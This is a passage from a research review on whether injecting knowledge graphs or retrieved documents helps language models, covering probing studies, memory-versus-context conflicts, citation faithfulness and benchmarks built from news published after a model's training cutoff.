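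They applied this probe to ERNIE and to K-Adapter, which keeps RoBERTa's weights fixed and trains additional layers on sentences matched to Wikidata triples. Each system integrated fewer than 30% of the triples. K-Adapter integrated 10.95% of birthplaces but less than 0.01% of birth and death dates. Adam Smith's birthplace, Kirkcaldy, just passed the threshold with a share of 0.108, while the share for Barack Obama's date of birth was practically zero.

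A larger injection corpus did not seem to help. For K-Adapter, there was almost no correlation (−0.0055) between a triple's share and the number of sentences expressing it. This compares triples within one corpus, which is less direct than training on corpora of different sizes. The result also contrasts with Chang and Wei's experiments, in which repetition improved recall. One possible reason is that K-Adapter was trained to identify the relation expressed in a sentence, which it could do by reading the sentence, without remembering the fact.

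The 30% figure probably understates what the models knew after injection. The probe measures change, so it can miss a fact that was already in the model. The threshold can also miss facts about entities with many connections, because the shares add up to 1 and at most nine of an entity's neighbours can have a share above 0.1. China has far more than nine neighbours in Wikidata, and only 0.12% of triples with the relation "country" passed. Neither problem easily explains the result for dates, since most people have only one date of birth and BERT-type models are unlikely to know most of those dates. Hou and colleagues suggest that these models handle numbers and time poorly.

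To check the probe, Hou and colleagues rebuilt both systems without the facts it had marked as not integrated. K-Adapter scored 75.95 on Open Entity with about 10% of its training sentences, compared with 75.94 with all of them. ERNIE's score rose from 73.19 to 74.62 with 62% of its entity vectors. On FIGER, a similar test with 113 types, both systems lost about half a point or less. FIGER scores fell further when the integrated facts were removed instead, which suggests that at least some injected facts affected the results.

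### Three explanations

If training a knowledge graph into a model doesn't improve its test score, the model may already have known the facts, the method may not have taught them, or the test may not have required them. A researcher could distinguish these explanations for a given fact by asking the original model for it closed-book, asking the model trained with the graph the same question, and running the test with the fact written in the input.

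| Explanation | Original model recalls the fact | Injected model recalls the fact | Test score when the fact is in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model already knew the fact | Yes | Yes | No change |
| The method did not deliver it | No | No | Rises |
| The test did not need it | No | Yes | No change |

The random-fact control shows whether the content of the injected facts affected the score, but not whether the model already knew them. If a developer injects facts about a thousand invented people through a module that the model ignores, relevant and random facts will give the same score, even though the model knew none of them. The scores would also be the same if the module worked perfectly but the test only required the model to mark the people's names.

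#### Did the models already know the facts?

Some evidence suggests that training text and knowledge graphs supply overlapping knowledge. Liu and colleagues tested K-BERT on two Chinese BERT models, one trained only on Wikipedia and one also trained on a large collection of questions and answers. Adding a general knowledge graph raised the Wikipedia model's score by 1.0 point on financial questions and 1.1 on legal ones, but raised the other model's score by only 0.2 and 0.4. On recognising names in financial news, both models gained 1.3 points. These are single scores and the differences are small, but the results on questions fit the idea that a graph adds less to a model trained on more text.

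*Drop Redundant, Shrink Irrelevant* (2021), by Ningyu Zhang and colleagues, proposes leaving out redundant facts and giving irrelevant ones less influence when injecting knowledge during pre-training. According to Fu and colleagues, it shows that redundant and irrelevant knowledge makes injection less efficient. This supports filtering the graph first, but it does not show that redundancy caused the tie between relevant and random facts, because irrelevant facts or poor delivery of the facts could also have caused it.

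Among the early studies, K-BERT's medical test comes closest to testing facts the model didn't already know. Liu and colleagues chose medicine because a BERT model trained on Wikipedia handles patient records poorly. When Fu and colleagues reran the test, the model scored 94.00 with relevant medical triples and 93.89 with random ones. If the model lacked those medical facts, prior knowledge can't explain why the scores were so close, but the published results don't show which facts it lacked.

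#### Did the tests need the facts?

On some tests, adding a knowledge graph clearly did not help. When K-BERT used the version of BERT trained only on Wikipedia, a general knowledge graph changed its scores by at most 0.2 points on three of four sentiment tests and added 1.0 point on the fourth. Liu and colleagues saw no significant effect and noted that emotional words are enough to tell whether a review is positive. ERNIE and BERT also scored about the same on GLUE, a general collection of language tests, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that GLUE does not require outside knowledge.

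Other tests give less clear evidence. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Bob Dylan wrote "Blowin' in the Wind" and "Chronicles: Volume One". To recognise him as both a songwriter and an author, a model has to know that the first is a song and the second is a book. But Open Entity has only six broad types, and the rest of the sentence often makes the type obvious. SQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer. On such tests, a tie between injecting relevant facts and injecting random ones is not surprising, even if the model had learned every injected fact.

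#### Did the method deliver the facts?

ERNIE's predictions were nearly identical with relevant and random entities, which suggests that little of the injected content affected its answers. Hou's result for dates suggests the same. Neither study tested the injected model with direct questions about the facts, which would have been the clearest check.

Training can fail to teach a model facts even when they are certainly new to it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, took copies of OLMo saved at different stages of pre-training and continued training them on biomedical abstracts. They mixed in an extended version of Chang's invented passages, each inserted ten times. Copies from later in pre-training learned the invented facts less well and forgot more of what they had known.

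The researchers link this to how broadly a model uses its stored information. They treat part of each layer as a set of memory vectors and measure the average share $p_i$ of activity that goes to each one. The entropy of these shares is high when a model uses many vectors and low when it relies on a few:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The total entropy over all layers fell steadily during pre-training. When Kim and colleagues made the inactive vectors more active, the models learned more and forgot less, but they did not do as well as versions saved earlier in pre-training with the same entropy. The early injection systems may have had the same difficulty learning, because they all started from finished models, but Kim and colleagues tested only OLMo.

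Training methods that conveyed the facts poorly and tests that didn't require those facts explain more of the published results than the models' prior knowledge does. Both problems can occur together.

### Injection by continued training

Later methods mostly leave the model's design unchanged and train it on more text. *KILM* (Xu, Namazifar and colleagues, 2023) inserted short Wikipedia descriptions after the linked names in Wikipedia articles and trained BART, a text-generating model, to restore the descriptions when they were missing. On a test of choosing which of several entities a name referred to, BART scored 42.7 before this training and 75.3 after it. A version that received the descriptions as ordinary sentences, for the same number of training steps, scored 30.9.

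Both versions started from the same model and received the same kind of descriptions, so the difference between them came from how the facts were presented, not from prior knowledge. But the test favoured the 75.3 version because the test prompts had the same structure as its training text.

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a small collection of documents many times and trained a model on the results. They used seven fixed prompts to produce texts such as key concepts, a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. For SQuAD, they took 200 Wikipedia passages and tested Qwen2.5 7B on 974 questions about them, without showing it the passages during the test.

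| Qwen2.5 7B on SQuAD questions | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| No further training, no passage | 31.31 |
| Trained on simple rephrasings | 86.86 |
| Trained on generated questions and answers | 89.63 |
| Trained with SPA | 91.27 |
| No further training, passage supplied | 91.38 |

SPA clearly taught the model the facts that the test required. By the formula for the gain from a knowledge base, it must have corrected at least 87% of the questions that the model originally got wrong, and more if it spoiled any of the others. Much of this success came from the amount of training text, which was about 120 million tokens, or 600,000 for each short passage. Even simple rephrasing worked well at that scale. Ovadia and colleagues had used only ten rewordings per passage and got much smaller gains. SPA still did no better than giving the model the passage.

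Unlike the early studies, Tang and colleagues report closed-book scores from before training for all three of their tests. After training, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 39.27% to 57.03% on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long documents. On MultiHop-RAG, which requires combining several articles, Llama 3 8B rose from 73.16% to 88.36% and Qwen2.5 7B from 60.91% to 86.64%.

Qwen's low starting score on SQuAD shows that it could not recall most of the answers, but it had almost certainly trained on the Wikipedia articles the questions come from. SPA may therefore have strengthened weak traces of these facts rather than added new ones. Calderon's study found that models sometimes store facts they cannot recall from a question alone. Every baseline except the original model trained on the same passages, so some of the gain may also have come from practice at giving short factual answers. Training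 on rewritten versions of unrelated passages would measure that effect, and would be the equivalent of the random-fact control.

### Injection by generated weight changes

In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) train a hypernetwork, a second network that produces changes to a model's weights. It takes a few facts as text and outputs small matrices, which are added to the weights in the later half of the model's layers. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork, not the model's original weights.

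The facts come from Wikidata5M, a graph with about 4.6 million entities and 22 million triples. The researchers followed chains of one to four triples and turned each chain into a question, such as where the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship was born. Their training set has 1.25 million of these questions.

They report how the model's error falls with size. The error *L* follows a power law, where *x* is the quantity they increase:

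$$L = a\,x^{b}$$

Doubling the size of the model receiving the facts reduced the error by about 14% (*b* = −0.226), and doubling the width of the hypernetwork reduced it by about 6%. On familiar subjects, ordinary fine-tuning improved slightly faster with model size than the hypernetwork did (*b* ≈ −0.25). On reworded questions from three subjects kept out of training, the hypernetwork improved faster, by about 7% per doubling compared with 5% for full fine-tuning.

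These results do not show that the model learned new facts. Dhankhar and colleagues say it may have already seen some of the facts in pre-training. They excluded relations with several possible answers and questions whose subject area was uncertain, but neither filter was based on what the model already knew. They also measured the original model's accuracy by subject, which was about 4.8% higher on the three excluded subjects than on the others. They use this difference to explain why the error on those subjects stayed close to the error on familiar ones.

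The test design is also a problem, because none of the triples behind the test questions appears in the training questions. Fine-tuning on the training set therefore never shows a model the tested facts, and its score can reflect only prior knowledge, reasoning and practice with the question format. The hypernetwork could do more if it receives the relevant fact at test time, but the paper describes its evaluation both ways, with and without this access. With access, the method would be closer to retrieval than to storing facts in advance.

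SPA's Wikipedia test and the hypernetwork study don't select facts that the model lacked. KBLaM, which was tested on an invented knowledge base, and WikiDYK, which was built from recent Wikipedia facts, come closer.

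## When is a knowledge base useful for facts the model has read?

A model may fail to produce a fact it read during training, or the fact may have changed since then. A knowledge base can correct the answer in both cases. It can also give users a source to check and give the model a reason to decline a question, though these benefits don't raise an accuracy score.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

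Calderon and colleagues tested separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. A fact counted as stored if most attempts at either task were correct. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but they failed the recall test on about a quarter or more when they answered immediately. For most of the facts they failed to recall, a knowledge base would only supply information already in the model's weights.

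Part of the gap between stored and recalled facts comes from the tests, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. The direction of the question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia sentence and 74% when it asked for the fact in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder when models could choose from four options, so models often recognise an answer they can't produce. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

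A knowledge base mostly supplies missing facts to a small model, but as models get larger, it increasingly helps them recall facts they have already stored. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had stored but could not immediately recall grew to as much as 40%.

A small hint can be enough for a model to answer correctly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The first few letters of "Florence" do rule out most other cities, but the models also solved most of the corrected questions by reasoning without the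 hint, which suggests that they had stored the answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) also suggests that models store more than they express. It estimated the knowledge of three models, and the estimates were 40% higher on average when based on the models' internal activity than when based on their outputs.

#### Reasoning as an alternative to retrieval

Extra reasoning recovers many of these facts without a knowledge base. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall immediately, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

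In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need only one fact. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler questions, so extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless. Real reasoning helped more. The model recovered most of that benefit with reasoning switched off when they gave it a short list of related facts from the reasoning, leaving out any statement that gave the answer. Reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

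*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they can, and that further training improves their recall.

Retrieved text can act as a reminder even when it doesn't contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the supplied text was not enough to answer them. Prior knowledge explains most of these successes, but some were on questions the models had missed without the text. In one example, the text listed a film's actresses, and the model had to recall which part one of them played in a television series. Chance and ambiguous questions account for other correct answers.

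### Facts that have changed

An up-to-date knowledge base can supply facts that have changed since a model's pre-training text ends, provided that the model uses it instead of its memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model such as Olmo 3, whose pre-training text ends in 2024, could only have learned the older answer, Argentina.

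Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested this by swapping answers in passages. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They used versions of T5 trained to answer Natural Questions from a retrieved passage, and kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original text. They then measured how often it kept the old answer:

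$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that kept the original and $p_s$ the share that followed the altered passage. Answers that did neither do not affect this memorization ratio.

The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the model's training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear in that set. The competing memory thus came largely from training on the same questions, which is closer to item contamination than to having read Wikipedia. Larger models relied more on memory, and the ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%, because the model learned to rely on the passage.

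By 2024, commercial models usually accepted a correction, but they also accepted many errors. In *ClashEval* (2024), GPT-4o followed the passage it was given 90.3% of the time when the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, and 60.8% of the time when the passage was wrong and the model's memory was right. Claude Opus followed the passage 90.1% and 31.3% of the time, so it was much better at telling a correction from a mistake.

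#### What current models do

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, each with one sentence that stated a false answer. In the first condition, the sentence came just before the question. In the second, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

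| Percent of answers that followed the false sentence | Sentence before the question | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

These results suggest that documents are useful for updating facts, since models rarely keep an old answer when a document contradicts it, but a wrong document can mislead them for the same reason. The figures probably overstate how often models abandon facts they have learned, because the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without the sentence. The effect of prior knowledge is clearer for popular subjects. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one on 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed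 third of subjects and 71.0% of those about the most-viewed third.

An instruction to rely on memory does not always work this well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions and ignore the accompanying passage. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible contrary claim, and 33.7% when the claim was contrary but plausible. Many of these passages came from real documents and the questions had more than one defensible answer, so the passages were more persuasive than a single false sentence, and the result is probably a better guide to what happens when two reputable sources disagree. Sun and colleagues also found the opposite failure. When the passage was supposed to decide the answer, GPT-5.2's score fell by about 31 points if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory.

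The wording of a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question. Larger models kept the memorised answer more often, partly because small ones often had no correct answer to keep. But for Qwen3 14B, changing only the form of the question moved the share of memorised answers by up to 95 points. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the false claim more often, by a median of 19 points. Measurements of how often a model keeps its memorised answer therefore apply only to prompts like those tested.

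Models may resist correction most on facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability is a better predictor than its popularity of whether a model will resist a contradicting passage. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse on PopQA, where popularity predicted resistance and the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not. But PopQA is a poor test of whether models accept updates to changing facts, because most of its facts are stable, such as who directed a film, and edits to an entry need not concern the fact in question.

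### Sources that a reader can check

A retrieved passage lets a system cite a source, which is useful even if the model would have answered correctly without it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model used that document to produce it. A model that knows where Dante was born could write "Florence" from memory and cite whichever passage fits. The reader could still verify the answer, but the citation would not be evidence of where the model got it. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

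*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and a stricter control. The model answered from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer onto the end of a passage it had not cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although Ledger's article was still available.

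The citation moved for 14.0% of statements on Natural Questions and for 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, but for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other developers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better, so rewarding right answers does not seem to make citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan note a more charitable explanation, that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may be obeying the instruction to answer from the text. They did not check individual cases to see which explanation fits.

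#### Telling memory from the passage

Brink and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell from a model's internal activity as it answered whether the answer came from memory or from a Wikipedia passage. If the model could recall a name, they removed it from the passage, so that the answer had to come from memory. If the model could not recall the name, they left it in, so that the answer had to come from the passage.

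The probe reached an F1 of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording gave some clues but not enough to explain the result. Without retraining, the probe was also at least 92% accurate on two other sets of questions. However, one set always had a useful passage and the other never had one, so a probe that only detected a passage would have done just as well. To rule this out, the researchers paired known facts with irrelevant passages, and the probe still assigned 92% of the answers to memory. It did worse, scoring 0.72, when an unrelated passage happened to contain the correct answer.

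When the model knew a fact and the passage also stated it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. If that is right, a knowledge base can be the source of most answers without changing the score. No one can confirm the figure directly, because either source alone was enough to produce the answer.

Errors were up to 70% more frequent when a model used an irrelevant passage instead of its memory, and about 30% more frequent when it used memory instead of a relevant passage. Each model needs its own probe, and the method requires access to the model's internal activity, so users of commercial chatbots can't apply it. Brink and colleagues also tested only short answers that name a person, place or thing.

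### Grounds for declining to answer

A system that searches a knowledge base can decline a question when the search finds nothing that answers it. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer, whether or not that answer is true. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 difficult cases labelled by people. The model did not need the right answer to do this, so a deployed system could make the same check.

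Retrieval by itself made models decline less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. When the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. But they also answered many of those questions correctly, so declining every time the text is insufficient would be too strict. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence, which raised accuracy on the questions it answered by 2 to 10 percentage points. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may decline more sensibly.

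A sufficiency check cannot catch a passage that is clear but wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test in which one of five passages gives a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four don't answer the question. The model should decline to answer, but telling small models to do so did not work reliably. Because no other passage contradicts the false one, a model would need some knowledge of the subject to recognize that it might be wrong. Prior knowledge is therefore useful to a retrieval system even when the documents are meant to supply the answers.

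### What a test on well-known facts can measure

Retrieval cannot raise a model's score on facts the model always recalls, so a test made only of such facts can measure only the harm that retrieval does. Measuring that harm is useful, because testing whether a model keeps a correct answer when a retrieved passage is wrong requires facts the model already knows.

| Benefit or risk | What accuracy on well-known facts shows | What would measure it |
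|---|---|---|
| Recall of stored facts | A gain, if the model misses some of the questions | Direct and reversed questions, with time to reason |
| Updates to changed facts | Nothing, if the old answer is still right | Facts that changed after the training cutoff |
| Resistance to wrong passages | How many right answers the model loses | Passages with false answers, in several prompt wordings |
| Sources to check | Nothing | Whether cited passages support the answers, and whether the model used them |
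| Declining to answer | Only whether the model declines too often | Questions that neither the model nor the documents can answer |

An outdated answer key can even reverse the results for facts that have changed. If the key still lists Argentina as world champions, it marks a model right for answering from memory and wrong for correctly using a current article. Swapping the answers in passages, as Longpre and colleagues did, avoids this problem and works with familiar facts. But it measures whether a model follows the text, and a model that always does so will accept a false correction as readily as a true one.

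## Can a test be built from facts newer than the model?

A model cannot have read about an event that happened after its training ended. A test made of such events should therefore show what a knowledge base adds when the model has nothing to recall. Researchers usually build one in six steps:

1. They fix the training cutoff of the model they want to test.
2. They collect documents published after that date.
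3. They pick out facts that the documents report for the first time.
4. They write questions about those facts.
5. They drop questions that the model can answer without the documents.
6. They repeat the process when the next model appears.

Early tests of this kind relied on Wikipedia or on human writers. *Entity Cloze by Date* (2022) sorted people, products and events by when they came into being and measured how well models filled gaps in Wikipedia sentences about them. TemporalWiki (2022) took its facts from changes between monthly copies of Wikipedia. RealTimeQA takes about 30 questions a week from news quizzes, and FreshQA has about 600 handwritten questions whose answers its makers keep up to date. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process.

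### Turning a day's news into a test

OKBench is a program that makes a test from the past 24 hours of news. It collects articles from 29 outlets, including CNN, Reuters, Al Jazeera and TechCrunch. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article, with instructions to ask only what a reader of the article could answer. The same model then checks the questions and discards those with vague names or dates. A run on the news of 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions and cost $4.21.

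Li, Xu and colleagues tested 26 models on these questions. The table shows five of them. For the second column, a word-matching search (BM25) supplied three of that day's articles. The last column shows results for a version of the test without answer options.

| Percent correct | No article | Three articles from search | Source article | No article, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.6 | 47.5 | 55.1 | 2.8 |
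| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.7 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | Not tested | 96.6 | 17.7 |

Search narrowed the gap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models from 26 points to less than 2. Only the smallest models had trouble using the article. The source article was among the first three search results for just 69% of the questions, but Llama 3.1 8B still answered 93% correctly, probably because other outlets had covered the same stories.

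### Why closed-book scores are not zero

GPT-4o chose the right option for 60% of the questions about news it could not have read. Without the answer options it scored 17.7%, and blind guessing on the questions it missed would raise that to only about 38%. Much of the remaining difference probably came from using older knowledge to rule out options, as Ovadia and colleagues suggested for Mistral. An election, for example, can be in the news for months before the result. The version without options also required the exact wording of the answer, so it may understate what GPT-4o knew.

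News articles repeat background, and OKBench turned some of it into questions about old facts, such as when the boxer George Foreman was born or in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed. Four reviewers checked 200 questions from a later run and judged 92% to be clear, but only 66% both clear and fresh. The 66% is rough, because individual reviewers rejected between 4 and 26 of their 60 questions as stale and seldom agreed on which ones. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore treat clarity as their main measure of quality, but freshness matters more for a test of what a knowledge base adds.

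The researchers also had their reviewers, four doctoral students, answer 100 questions before reading the articles. They got 10 right, which the researchers take as confirmation that prior knowledge is not enough. But a language model has been trained on far more text than the students have read, so their score doesn't show what a model would know. The score is also lower than blind guessing would give, probably because the form let people answer "I do not know".

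Stricter checking removes most machine-written questions. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, had a model write 8,415 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, checked them all by hand, and kept the 1,713 that were specific and hard to predict. One rejected question, from an April 2022 article, asked which horse had won the previous year's Grand National.

Questions without answer options leave less room for guessing. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models short-answer questions about events after their cutoffs, and the models got between 1.3% and 10.0% right without documents. A small risk remains because reports published before an event can give away its outcome. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) takes its questions from news of 17 and 18 November 2025, months after its models' cutoffs, but notes that earlier text may have foreshadowed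 some of the events.

### When a new entry holds an old fact

Wikipedia and Wikidata record the date of every edit, so researchers can find new material automatically. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two copies of Wikidata and generates questions from triples that are new or changed in the later copy. But a triple's date is the day an editor entered it, and the fact itself may be much older. For example, an editor might add a medieval poet's birthplace in June 2025.

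*LiveSearchBench* compares 300 questions based on changes between May and August 2025 with 300 based on changes in late 2021, which the tested models could have seen in training. Qwen2.5 14B answered 20.9% of the older questions correctly without retrieval and 52.8% with it. On the newer questions, its score rose from 7.0% to 26.6%. The paper reports that retrieval helps more on the new facts, but this is true only relative to the score without retrieval. In percentage points, all three Qwen models gained less on the new facts, and Llama 3.2 3B gained about the same on both.

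So new facts can be harder to find as well as impossible to recall. Few web pages mention an entity that Wikidata has only just listed. The difficulty of finding them lowers *b*, the accuracy on unknown facts in the formula for the gain, and can outweigh the effect of a lower closed-book score. The two sets may also differ in difficulty by chance.

Every day, Wikipedia's "Did you know" section features about ten facts from articles that editors have recently created or greatly expanded. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, used it to build WikiDYK, a set of 12,290 facts and 77,180 questions. Each fact is dated by when it appeared in the section, from January 2022 to April 2025, but the fact itself may be much older. The paper's main example, that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a woman's point of view, is about a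 song released in 2005. Some of the models tested had cutoffs in 2023, so part of the set had appeared in the section before those cutoffs.

Zhang and colleagues take near-zero closed-book scores as evidence that the facts are new to the models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the direct questions correctly. But it also did poorly on much older entries, scoring 12.0% on those from 2004 and 3.8% on those from 2009. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.3% on the 2009 entries and 0.2% on the recent ones. A near-zero score can therefore mean that the facts are obscure rather than that the model never read them.

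### How much of WikiDYK could models learn?

For an experiment on knowledge injection, it matters more that the model cannot produce the facts before training, and WikiDYK meets that condition. Zhang and colleagues trained models on all the facts, 1,000 times each. They then asked about the facts directly, asked questions that combined a fact with older knowledge, and tested older knowledge alone to see what the models had forgotten.

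| Percent of answers containing the right name or phrase | Direct question | Combined with older knowledge | Older knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 1.9 | 1.0 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to predict the next word | 1.5 | 0.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to fill gaps | 16.1 | 3.2 | 42.0 |
| Flan-T5 770M before training | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10.5 |
| Flan-T5 770M, trained to fill gaps | 46.1 | 3.9 | 15.5 |
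| Llama 3.1 8B with three retrieved articles | 25.9 | 21.0 | 40.9 |

Training Llama on 1,000 repetitions of the plain text produced no gain on the direct questions, and Llama lost some of its earlier knowledge. This fits earlier evidence that a model learns to use a fact better from varied wordings than from exact repetition. Filling gaps helped Llama, and it helped Flan-T5, which is about a tenth of Llama's size, far more.

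The researchers think Flan-T5 learned more because it reads the words on both sides of a gap, while Llama reads only from left to right. The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because the researchers adjusted all of Flan-T5's weights but trained only small added modules for Llama, and the two models had different pre-training.

No trained model in the table could do much with the facts beyond repeating them. Flan-T5 answered 46.1% of the direct questions but only 3.9% of those that combined a new fact with an older one. Retrieval did much better than that on the combined questions but worse than Flan-T5 on the direct ones, though the set-up was weak, with a small search model and three whole articles in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not measure accuracy with the correct context supplied, so it is unclear whether the search or the reading failed. Retrieval also lowered Llama's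 score on older knowledge by almost 18 points, since most of the articles were irrelevant to those questions.

### Do search agents search, or confirm what they know?

A search agent may guess the answer from memory and use the web only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* first looks for signs of this on existing tests. Without tools, models solved up to 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, where a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. The researchers then let six models search a collection from which they had removed every document that supported the answers. The average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. More than half of the agents' queries built on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result.

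The drop from 26.1% to 6.2% may overstate how badly failed searches mislead a model. The closed-book prompt instructed models to make their best guess, while the standard search prompt instructed them to avoid unsupported speculation. Some models may therefore have held back guesses they would have given without search.

The researchers built a test of 335 questions to keep models from relying on memory. They took records from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They kept events from the previous 90 days but left out widely reported ones, because further training can add famous events to a model within days. Annotators then wrote questions that take several searches and include at least one clue from those 90 days.

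Reviewers tried to replace every recent page in the evidence with an older one, and rejected the question if they succeeded. This is a much stronger check on freshness than a publication date, and it allows the answer to be old. For example, one question asks in which year a flaw appeared in an email marketing tool. The answer is 2020, but the first clue is a different flaw that became public in 2026.

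All 11 models scored below 2% on the new questions without search. With search they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the individual drops range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. The ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0% but scored 33.9% on the new questions, below DeepSeek V3.2, which had ranked last among them on BrowseComp.

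People found the two tests about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This is good evidence that the models lost points because they could no longer rely on memory. Search may also have contributed, since every model used the same search service, and pages about obscure recent events may be hard to find through it.

### When does a model's training end?

A test built from facts newer than the model needs a reliable cutoff date, which asking the model does not provide. Pęzik and colleagues report that OpenAI gave July 2024 as the cutoff for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, while the model's own answer was September 2021. Its accuracy on their news questions fell sharply for dates after September 2023.

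Some models have more than one cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 2, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. They suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on a full range of text up to early 2023 and on a smaller selection of later text. Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, because developers may train a model to decline questions about events it has read about. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about the middle period and 95% of those about the last.

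*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures the cutoff month by month. Li, Wan and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial news for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. For each model, they fit a curve that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and ends at a low level. The measured cutoff is the first month at the low level.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Measured boundary |
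|---|---|---|
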